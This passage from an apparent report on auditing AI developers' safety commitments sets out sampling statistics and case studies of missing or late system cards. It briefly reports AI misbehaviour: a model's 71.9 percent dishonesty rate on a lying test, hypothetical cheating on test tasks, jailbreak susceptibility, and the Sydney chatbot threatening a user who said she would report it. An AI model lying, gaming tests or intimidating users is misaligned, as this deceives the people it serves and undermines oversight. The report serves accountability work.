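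Smaller units bring a risk of counting the same lapse several times. Suppose a developer has forty minor products that run on ten models, four products to each, and it forgets to publish a system card for one model. In a list of products, that one omission looks like four breaches. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of products per model, and ρ measures how similar results are across products on the same model, usually from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the forty products provide about as much information as 40 ÷ 2.5 = 16 unrelated ones. For system cards ρ is 1, so the forty products provide only as much information as ten.

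The list also needs a start date and an end date. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. The PCAOB recommends a selection method that can pick items from the whole period, which stops a checker from looking only at the latest releases.

### Rating visibility before compliance

The visibility ratings have to come before the compliance checks, because a checker who has just found a lapse may be inclined to rate the product as obscure.

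The number of users would be a natural measure of a deployment's visibility, but companies rarely publish it for a single model. Search volume can stand in for it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) narrowed 95 candidates to 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent counted as important enough if it attracted at least 10,000 Google searches, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had signed certain safety commitments. The two developer criteria don't help rate a product's visibility, because even an obscure product from Google would meet them. The search figure is more useful, but Staufer and colleagues note that people may not search by name for an agent inside a larger product, and that business tools attract fewer searches than consumer ones.

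A deployment with low visibility can also have many users. In March 2026 OpenAI began switching paying ChatGPT users to GPT-5.4 mini when they reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but did not list GPT-5.4 mini in the model menu. Many people may have used it without knowing its name.

Press coverage has a different weakness, in that a breach can itself attract coverage. Grok Code Fast 1, for instance, got into the news partly because it exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty. A checker can reduce this problem by counting only articles from the first week and ignoring any about a breach.

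As an illustration, a release could get one point for each of these:

- The developer published a launch post that presents it as a main new model.
- At least five of ten news outlets, chosen in advance, covered it in its first week.
- People searched for its name at least 10,000 times in its first month.

A release with three points would be a flagship, and one with no points or one point would be low-visibility. Releases with two points would form a middle group, left out of the main comparison. Other cut-offs would also work if the checker writes them down first. Ideally, different people would rate visibility and judge compliance.

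### Why handy examples mislead

Well-known products are the easiest to check. Wan and colleagues scored one flagship per company, including o3 for OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 for Google, as listed in a table in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Like Wang and colleagues' scores, these results can't be extended to minor products.

Samples drawn from press reports overstate the breach rate, because journalists are more likely to write about a broken promise than a kept one. Suppose a developer made 120 low-visibility deployments and broke a promise in six of them. If reporters wrote about four of those six and four of the deployments with no breach, a checker who relied on the press would find a breach rate of 50 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

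Random selection avoids both errors. It needn't replace targeted checks, since some deployments may be too important to leave to chance. The PCAOB tells financial auditors to examine items of that kind individually and keep them out of the sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether people at AI companies still understand the research that AI does for them. Auditors would choose most of their targets freely, but select some at random or by organisational unit to follow trends. Someone checking safety commitments can likewise follow up every tip, as long as they keep the results separate from those of the random checks.

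A simple random sample may include very few deployments of a rare kind. The solution is to divide the list into groups, a method known as stratified sampling, and draw a random sample from each. The PCAOB tells auditors who do this to project the results for each group separately and then add them up. In this invented example, the checker examines twelve deployments of each kind:

| Group | On the list | Checked | Breaches found | Projected breaches |
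|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor products | 84 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Regional launches | 24 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| API customers' products | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 120 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Each minor product in the sample stands for seven on the list, so a breach in one counts as seven. The weighted breach rate is 19 ÷ 120, or 16 percent. Without the weights it would be 10 ÷ 36, or 28 percent, because the sample heavily overrepresents API customers' products. The weighted rate is still sensitive to single breaches, since one more among the twelve minor products would raise it to 26 ÷ 120, or 22 percent.

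Some of the chosen deployments will be impossible to check, and replacing them with easier ones would turn the random sample back into a convenience sample. When an auditor testing a company's controls can't check an item, the PCAOB's default is to count it as a failure. That is reasonable for an auditor, who has access to the company's records and can expect to find the paperwork. For an outsider without that access, it is fairer to record the result as "cannot tell".

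### How many checks are enough

The smallest useful study asks only whether a developer breaks its promises at all. Accountants call the method discovery sampling. The auditor picks a sample large enough that at least one failure would probably turn up if failures were as common as some chosen rate. If a share p of a very large number of deployments are breaches, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

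1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the breach rate is 5 percent, it takes at least 59 checks to have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding one or more breaches. The minimum is 29 checks at a rate of 10 percent and 299 at a rate of 1 percent.

A short list needs fewer checks, because each one uses up part of the list. Take the developer with 120 deployments and six breaches. After 47 checks, 73 deployments remain unchecked, and the checker will have missed every breach only if all six are among those 73. The chance of that is

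(73 × 72 × 71 × 70 × 69 × 68) ÷ (120 × 119 × 118 × 117 × 116 × 115) = 0.047

So 47 checks find at least one breach about 95 percent of the time. With 46 the figure is 94.9 percent.

If the checks find no breaches, the breach rate could still be above zero. *Missing data as data* describes the "rule of three", which it credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under this rule, when n checks find no cases, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. After 30 clean checks, a breach rate of 10 percent is still possible. The rule sets the upper limit too high when the sample is a large part of the list. For 47 clean checks, it gives a limit of 6.4 percent. If those checks came from a list of 120, the calculation above makes six breaches unlikely, so the limit is five breaches, or 4.2 percent.

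The PCAOB gives almost the same figures for attribute sampling, in which auditors estimate how often a control fails. If an auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent and finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is higher may be acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more failures, they may conclude that the risk is too high. Two failures are only 3.3 percent of the sample, but a population with a true rate of 5 percent would produce two or fewer failures about 42 percent of the time.

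These calculations assume that the checker recognises every breach in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before relying on a count of zero. If a checker recognises only 80 percent of breaches, a true breach rate of 5 percent looks like 4 percent, and it takes 74 checks instead of 59 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

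### A worked comparison

Comparing flagships with low-visibility deployments takes more data than finding a single breach. Suppose that 19 of 20 flagship releases (95 percent) and 30 of 40 low-visibility ones (75 percent) meet an indicator. The gap is then 20 percentage points.

To see how much of that gap could be chance, a checker can use a method from the statistician Robert Newcombe. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, a paper on medical tests, sets out the formula. The first step is to calculate a 95 percent interval for each group with Wilson's method, which suits small samples and extreme shares. This gives 76.4 to 99.1 percent for the flagships and 59.8 to 85.8 percent for the others. The second step combines the distances between the shares and the ends of their intervals:

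lower limit = 20 − √((95 − 76.4)² + (85.8 − 75)²) = −1.5

upper limit = 20 + √((99.1 − 95)² + (75 − 59.8)²) = 35.7

The interval runs from about −1.5 to 36 points, so the results are consistent with a very large gap and, just barely, with no gap. The simpler textbook formula gives 3.5 to 36.5 points, which excludes zero and could lead a checker to report a difference. The CBU statistics Wiki, kept by a research unit in Cambridge, relays advice to prefer the Wilson-type interval because the simpler one is biased when the difference is near zero or 100 points.

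That interval estimates the developer's general tendency, treating the 20 flagships as a sample of all those it might release. A checker may want to know only what the developer did in the period on the list. If it released only those 20 flagships, the 95 percent figure is exact. If the other 40 deployments were a random sample from a list of 120, the gap for the period is roughly 10 to 30 points, and chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain it. The same results can therefore support a firm statement about the period but only a tentative one about the developer's general tendency.

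Before starting, the checker can work out how many releases a comparison of habits would need. Suppose the true shares are 95 and 80 percent, and the checker wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance. The number needed in each group is about

7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.80)² = 72.4

The 7.85 depends only on the chosen levels of 5 and 80 percent. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 76, so about 75 is a fair target. Few developers have that many flagship releases. OpenAI's changelog has about seven from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, counting only the main model of each generation. At a rate of seven every fifteen months, the company would need more than thirteen years to reach 75. Combining releases from several developers would reach 75 sooner, but the result would describe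 the industry and could hide large differences between companies.

### Pairing minor releases with flagships

A checker can learn more from a small number of flagships by matching each minor release with the flagship closest to it in date and capability. For instance, GPT-5.4 mini came out twelve days after GPT-5.4. The same version of a safety framework is likely to cover both models in such a pair, and the same staff may have worked on both.

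Suppose a checker has 20 pairs, each with a flagship and a minor release. The developer kept its promise for both releases in eight pairs, for neither in six, and for only the flagship in the other six. So 14 of the 20 flagships passed, and 8 of the 20 minor releases did. If the checker ignores the pairing, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time. If the checker uses the pairing, only the six pairs with different results count. If either release were equally likely to be the one that failed, the same type of release would fail in all six pairs only 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3 percent, of the time. Pairing helps here because it removes the effect of anything that made both releases fail together, such as a period when the developer published no test results.

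Some differences within a pair may still have nothing to do with visibility. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about the sources of their code-writing models, compared successive releases within a model family. It also compared models of different sizes from the same release, as a baseline for how much scores vary without a new release. An audit of safety commitments could similarly pair flagships with each other. If neighbouring flagships often get different answers on an indicator, a difference between a flagship and a minor release on that indicator is weaker evidence that visibility matters.

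Matching by date and matching by capability can also give different partners. GPT-6 Luna came out in September 2026, nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI recommends it as a replacement for GPT-4o, a flagship from 2024. Astra is the right partner by date, but the closest match in capability may be a much older model under an older framework. For most indicators, date should take priority because it determines which promises were in force. The checker can record the difference in capability beside each pair.

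Pairing several minor releases with the same flagship double counts the flagship, just as including several products built on one model double counts the model, so twenty minor releases paired with seven flagships provide less evidence than twenty separate pairs. Pairing also cannot separate the effects of visibility and capability if every minor model is weaker than its flagship, because either lower visibility or lower capability could explain a missing test result. One model deployed in two places, one prominent and one obscure, makes a better pair because its capability is the same in both.

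## Comparing the safety documents of major and minor releases

A checker who has paired minor releases with flagships can start by comparing their safety documents, which are public and dated. The documents show what a developer told the public about its tests, but not whether the tests were good or whether the safeguards work once people start using the model.

### Five questions for each pair

The checker asks the same questions about both releases:

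- Does the model have a system card?
- How long after the release did the card appear?
- Which version of the model did the developer test?
- Which dangers did the tests cover?
- Did anyone outside the company test the model?

The first question needs more than a yes or no because some models share a card. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) concentrates on two models and puts the results for the others, including a very small "nano" model made for developers, in an appendix. Such an appendix should count as a card if it has results for the small model itself.

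Other cards rely on a different model's card for some of their content. In Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, from March 2026, the entries for known limitations and acceptable uses only refer to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, a flagship from the previous November. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a flagship, has the same cross-references. Someone who read only the Flash-Lite card might mistakenly attribute them to the model's low visibility.

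The delay runs from the first day anyone outside the company could use the model by any route, including an API released before the app, to the day the card appeared. The checker should also save a copy of the card, because developers edit cards after publishing them. AI Lab Watch describes one such edit in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The first version of the card for xAI's flagship Grok 4 mentioned testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A day or two later, xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change and left the card's date as 20 August 2025. The edited card still cited outside tests of the model's hacking ability but no longer said who had done them.

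Developers do not always test the exact version they release. xAI explained in the model card for Grok Code Fast 1 that it ran the refusal and honesty tests on the final version but the biology and hacking tests on a nearly final one. Testing a nearly final version is usually a small compromise. Results from an older model are weaker evidence because they depend on an argument that the new model is no more dangerous, and the checker should record that argument along with the results.

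The list of dangers to compare should come from the developer's safety promises, because the model card covers only what the developer chose to report. xAI gave Grok Code Fast 1 the same tests as Grok 4, except those for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The sycophancy test is the most important omission, because xAI's framework lists it as one of two example tests for loss of control. Skipping it didn't breach the framework, because xAI wrote only that it "may" use those tests. In general, a gap between two model cards counts against the developer only if the developer had promised the missing part.

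### GPT-4.1, a model without a card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with two smaller versions, mini and nano, and at first sold all three only through the API. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that the new models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". GPT-4.1 completed 54.6 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, compared with 33.2 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

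GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February as a research preview, is a suitable flagship for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes extensive safety tests before deployment, which found no significant increase in risk over existing models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1, it also announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July, because the new model was as good or better at many tasks and much cheaper. API customers therefore had three months to move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.1, which had no system card.

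Whether this broke a promise depends on which models the commitments cover. The White House text that OpenAI signed in July 2023 requires a report only if a new model is more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. If "current" means when the new model is released, the frontier for GPT-4.1 included OpenAI's own reasoning model o1. In OpenAI's comparison, o1 beat GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (75.7 percent to 66.3) and competition mathematics (74.3 percent to 48.1), but it trailed on software engineering, where it scored 41.0 percent. GPT-4.1 was probably not more powerful overall, so the commitment did not cover it. The Seoul definition of frontier AI leads to the same answer, though less clearly, because it includes models that only match the most advanced ones. If "current" means July 2023, the White House text probably did cover GPT-4.1, since the best models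 then included the much older GPT-4.

OpenAI's explanation therefore fits the likelier reading of its promises in these two agreements. But the missing information could still have been useful to customers. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a red-teaming company, tested GPT-4.1 after OpenAI released it without a safety report, and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but one of OpenAI's own later figures was consistent with this result.

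OpenAI published its figures on a new website, the Safety Evaluations Hub, in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 on ordinary harmful requests and 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. But it scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, lower than GPT-4o mini and o3, according to VentureBeat. Abdullahi (2025) gave the same scores in *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* and recalled the criticism OpenAI received in April for not publishing safety details. None of the scores in either article measures help with biological weapons or the ability to hack, both central subjects of a safety framework.

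OpenAI published no safety scores for GPT-4.1 while the model was available only through the API, but published some a month later, in May, when the model reached the app. Differences in capability cannot explain the change, because the model was the same. OpenAI may have published the scores because it expected more people to look for them. It may also have published them then because its new safety evaluations hub, which covered several models, launched that month.

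The GPT-5 card lists OpenAI's next nano model as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, and the appendix includes results for it. OpenAI had treated two very similar products differently within four months. This also counts against a simple explanation, and it means neither release alone is good evidence of a habit.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the older model's tests

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models do extra computation on hard problems. On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade to it for subscribers to its AI Ultra plan and, through the API, for selected researchers, engineers and companies. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, gave no safety results. It reported a score of 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

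In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google promises to assess the risks of a new frontier model for its first external deployment. It also promises to assess later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", although it need not repeat steps where an earlier assessment is still appropriate. This passage does not commit Google to publishing the assessments.

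Google's account of the Deep Think upgrade changed, according to Gallagher. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

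In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes it as settled that the upgraded Deep Think is a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. He reports that Google corrected its first statement but still did not think the upgrade technically triggered the framework's requirements. Google's position is hard to defend given the test scores. Without Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which was 46 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. The upgraded Deep Think scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

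The older assessment was also a weak basis for claims about a stronger model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* examines how Gemini 3 Pro in particular might help someone cause mass harm, and describes its estimates of that harm as highly uncertain.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong issue. A model's performance depends partly on how much computation it uses to answer, and Brown argued that anyone willing to pay could already build a system that used more than Deep Think did. He proposed that developers measure what a model can do when someone spends, say, $1,000 on running it. If they did, he argued, releasing Deep Think would probably have made no meaningful difference to safety compared with Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could already build a system that matched Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro in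 such a system from the start, and that otherwise Deep Think needed its own tests.

Both were writing when people believed the upgrade still ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Brown's argument works for a setting that gives the same model more computing power, but it doesn't justify using an old model's results for a new model.

A checker would need separate indicators for whether Google assessed the upgraded Deep Think before launch and whether it published the results by then. The checker could not tell whether Google finished the tests before launch, because only the spokesperson's statement suggests that it did. According to Mowshowitz, Google's later safety documents cover Deep Think and conclude that it is no more dangerous than the ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro once its extra cost is counted. Google did not publish the results by launch, although the passage in the framework did not require it to. Not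 publishing by then could matter under California's law, which was already in force, if the upgrade counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model.

The week's delay probably did little harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached several of the warning levels in Google's tests, but Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the same ones. The case matters more as an example of how a developer can define a product. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* covered an earlier Deep Think separately, but Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) treats Deep Think as an optional setting of the flagship. Outsiders would expect a card for Deep Think if Google called it a product, but the flagship's card may seem to be enough when Google calls it a setting. A checker should ask which model is running, whatever the developer calls the release.

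### Grok Code Fast 1 and its model card

xAI documented Grok Code Fast 1 more promptly than its flagship. On 17 July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. The card for Grok 4 followed in August, more than a month later. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 is dated 26 August, the same week that xAI announced the model. xAI had not firmly promised to publish it. In its framework, xAI said only that it might share leading test results with "relevant audiences" when it made major new releases.

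The card also contained the 71.9 percent dishonesty rate that exceeded xAI's 50 percent limit. xAI excused this result by saying that few people would use the model as a general assistant. Yet in the introduction to its tests, xAI wrote that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model", and gave this as the reason for running nearly the same tests as for Grok 4. Both statements may be true, since a possible use need not be common. But it is odd to dismiss a result because general use is unlikely when the possibility of general use was the reason for the test.

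Critics disagree about how much the limit mattered. AI Lab Watch cites a MASK example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if its answer contradicts what it says when someone asks it neutrally. AI Lab Watch thinks lying under this sort of pressure has almost nothing to do with whether a model would pursue goals of its own, and that even if it did, 50 percent would be far too high a limit. Gallagher thinks the programming excuse is wrong about the risk, because loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts on a user's behalf than when it only chats.

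If AI Lab Watch is right, breaking the limit made the model hardly any more dangerous, and keeping to it would have been weak evidence that the model was safe. The earlier answer is still "not met".

xAI had a better defence available. In a passage on deployment decisions, the framework allows that for some kinds of release the benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A generous reader could treat this as an exception to every limit in the document. But xAI's example was a model with hacking skills, released only to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 neither cites the passage nor weighs the benefits of the release against the test result. When xAI (2025) revised the framework that December, it kept the limit and added no exception for programming models.

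The August framework also limited models to answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The card reports an answer rate of zero for a general set of harmful requests, but AI Lab Watch noted that xAI did not say whether the model met the biology and chemistry limit, so that indicator is rated "cannot tell".

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI never acknowledged breaking the limit, but it printed the figure in a public card. If it had published nothing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in April, a checker would have had to answer "cannot tell" and there would have been no news story. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, raised the same problem when Deep Think came out without safety results, arguing that companies are criticised for disclosing risks but escape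 criticism if they disclose nothing. A checker can reduce this unfairness by always reporting "cannot tell" answers next to breaches.

### Lapses in flagship releases

Like Grok 4, Google's flagship Gemini 2.5 Pro received its model card late, after its release in March 2025. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that sixty British lawmakers later signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The activist group PauseAI published the letter.

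OpenAI did publish a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, but critics objected to its contents. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 as its most advanced for programming, and it was the first that the company rated "High" for hacking ability. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts contrary to what its developer and users want. OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

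OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The answer to the indicator is "not met" on their reading but "cannot tell" on OpenAI's, since nobody can determine whether the safeguards applied and outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI kept its promise.

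A more recent dispute concerns some of the most heavily publicised releases of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an allegation by the Midas Project. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that California's law required. Under it, OpenAI assigns each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks:

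- hacking
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers for any of these risks.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It said that its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. This is a reasonable answer for hacking, because OpenAI published test results under the older framework and gave Astra the highest rating, "Critical". The answer is much less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project says that the older framework doesn't assess that risk. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. To settle the allegation,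 a checker would need to know whether it did, and whether the exact wording required publication.

| Release | Type | Documents on release day | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | API only | No card | Some scores after a month, still no card |
| Deep Think upgrade | Limited access | No new safety results | Card for Gemini 3.1 Pro after a week |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Minor product | Card from the same week, with a result over xAI's limit | xAI removed the limit by June 2026 |
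| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flagship | No card | Delayed report |
| Grok 4 | Flagship | No card | Card after more than a month |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Flagship | Card, with disputed safeguards | OpenAI called the wording ambiguous |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flagship | Card without risk tiers | OpenAI said it had complied |

High visibility did not prevent lapses. Outsiders were almost certain to notice a missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, but the companies released the models anyway. One possible reason is that keeping a promise costs more for a flagship, whereas in the simple cost model from the beginning, this cost was roughly the same for every release. If a flagship has to wait two weeks for its safety report, the company may lose customers to a rival, while a similar delay to a minor product costs little. This explanation fits Gallagher's finding that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict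 with releasing a model. More important launches would then bring both more publicity, which may encourage companies to keep their promises, and more commercial pressure to break them. A study could therefore find no gap between flagships and minor products even if publicity did have this effect.

The table includes only releases that attracted attention, so it cannot measure the gap between major and minor releases. Suppose a company makes 20 flagship releases with lapses in four, and outsiders notice all four. It also makes 100 minor releases with lapses in 40, and outsiders notice only four of those. The public record then has four lapses of each kind, although the true rate is 20 percent for flagships and 40 percent for minor releases. Even OpenAI's missing tiers may have gone unnoticed for a while, since Forlini's article appeared eleven days after Astra came out but more than ten weeks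 after the preview of GPT-5.6.

The cases suggest that visibility may affect what kind of lapse occurs. The flagships in the table all eventually got a safety document, and later disputes were about its contents. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex could quote page 29 of its card against OpenAI, while critics of GPT-4.1 had no card and had to rely on outside tests until May. With so few cases, though, this is only a pattern to look for in a proper sample.

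### Agent products and differences in behaviour

A wider survey avoids some of the problems of picking cases from the news. Staufer and colleagues looked for published safety information on 30 AI agents for their AI Agent Index. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself. The survey found no published results from the developer's internal safety tests for 25 agents (83 percent) and no information about testing by outsiders for 23 (77 percent).

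These figures show that safety documents about products are scarce even near the top of the market. They can't show whether obscure agents do worse, because the index included only fairly prominent agents or developers. Many agents run on a model that has its own card, but that card may not cover what the agent adds, such as access to a user's email or permission to spend money. Most of the missing documents are probably not breaches, because developers have mainly promised to report on models, and a model-level promise would not cover many of the 30 agents.

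Outside testers can also compare how two models behave. If they found that a developer's flagship cheats in 10 percent of test tasks and its cheap model in 50 percent, that would look like the gap between major and minor releases that a checker is searching for.

However, the two models may differ in more than visibility. If the flagship is from a newer generation, it may cheat less because the developer's training improved.

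Even a fair comparison would reveal a breach only if the developer had made a promise about the behaviour. xAI's limit on MASK was such a promise. Google's September 2025 framework had no similar limit on cheating. In it, Google covered misalignment only in an exploratory way and said it had set no explicit criteria for accepting or rejecting that kind of risk. Under that version, a model could cheat in most of its test runs without exceeding any limit that would stop its release.

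The safeguards a developer must provide can also depend on the size of the deployment. If one of Google's models is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, the company may consider the scope of its deployment when deciding whether they are sufficient. Google reasons that a small, private deployment may pose much less risk than a large public one. It could therefore meet the same commitment in two releases that have different safeguards and behave differently.

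A difference in behaviour between models is still worth investigating. If a small model cheats far more often than the developer's flagship, the checker can look at whether the small model's card reports the problem and whether the developer relied on the flagship's tests. Suppose the card cites the flagship's honesty tests instead of running new ones, and outside tests then show that the small model is much less honest. The developer's argument for skipping the tests has failed, and the developer may well have broken a promise to test for dishonesty.

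### Anthropic's company-wide risk report

Anthropic publishes system cards too, but it reports on its models as a group as well. It issues a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. In an earlier edition, Anthropic assessed how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose and listed every Claude model by release date in an appendix.

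This approach covers minor models without anyone having to decide that they are important enough for a report. The overall assessment has to account for all of the company's systems, including small models that get little attention at launch. The August report also discusses Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic has no plans to release. A reporting system tied to public launches could have left it out.

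An overall rating in a company-wide report reveals little about any one model. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A customer choosing a small Claude model can't tell from that rating how the model did on a particular test, so the report supplements a system card but can't replace one. A checker should not answer "met" to a question about a small model just because a company-wide report exists.

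The report uncovered a lapse that comparing system cards would have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights a disclosure about the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Because the gap affected one way of accessing the models, a system card could have described the model and its filters accurately while those chats went unfiltered.

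Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition had changed his mind. Anthropic had disclosed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. His approval assumed that the company had not left out the worst, which outsiders can't confirm from the report.

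## Checking a launch limited to one country or language

Developers write system cards mainly for models, so a launch in one country often has no safety document of its own. A checker has to look at the launch itself and ask:

- Did it go through the same approval as the developer's main releases?
- Do the safeguards work in the local language?
- Can people there use the protective features offered elsewhere, such as age checks, parental controls and links to crisis helplines?

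Outsiders rarely learn anything about approval, because it happens inside the company. They know about one case mostly because former employees talked.

### Microsoft's Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India, before launching it publicly in February 2023. Microsoft builds many products on OpenAI's models, and the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release.

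In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo claimed in a New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the Indian test had bypassed this board. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that April. He said he was told that Microsoft did not get the Safety Board's approval before the test, which some OpenAI employees believed used a then-unreleased version of GPT-4. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

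Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the Indian tests were Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

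Later accounts supported Kokotajlo. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) summarised a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, which describes an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. OpenAI's independent directors learned of it informally, and it added to their distrust of Sam Altman, the chief executive they dismissed in November 2023. Windows Central relayed a similar account from the Wall Street Journal, but Hagey works there, so the two accounts probably share sources.

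In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the GPT-4 test in India and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft also did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. It is unclear how OpenAI could advise against a test its leaders had not heard about, though more junior staff may have known. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

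After the investigation came out, Microsoft corrected its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam, which did not quote the company. The reported correction concerns only which model Microsoft used. But Shaw's denial no longer holds, because it rested on the claim that no OpenAI model was involved, in which case the Safety Board would have had nothing to review. The only approval Shaw mentioned was for a release in early 2023, after the Indian test.

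So the company almost certainly used GPT-4, and probably did so without approval. Direct proof would be board records showing when it reviewed GPT-4 and when the first Indian user could reach it. A checker who accepted the company's denial in 2024 would have been wrong about the model, and probably about the approval too.

### The complaints nobody followed up

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. The Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes Gupta's exchange with it. Gupta compared Sydney to a robot called Sofia and threatened to report it when it became hostile. Sydney replied, "You cannot report me to anyone", and said nobody would listen. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled what American users saw the following February.

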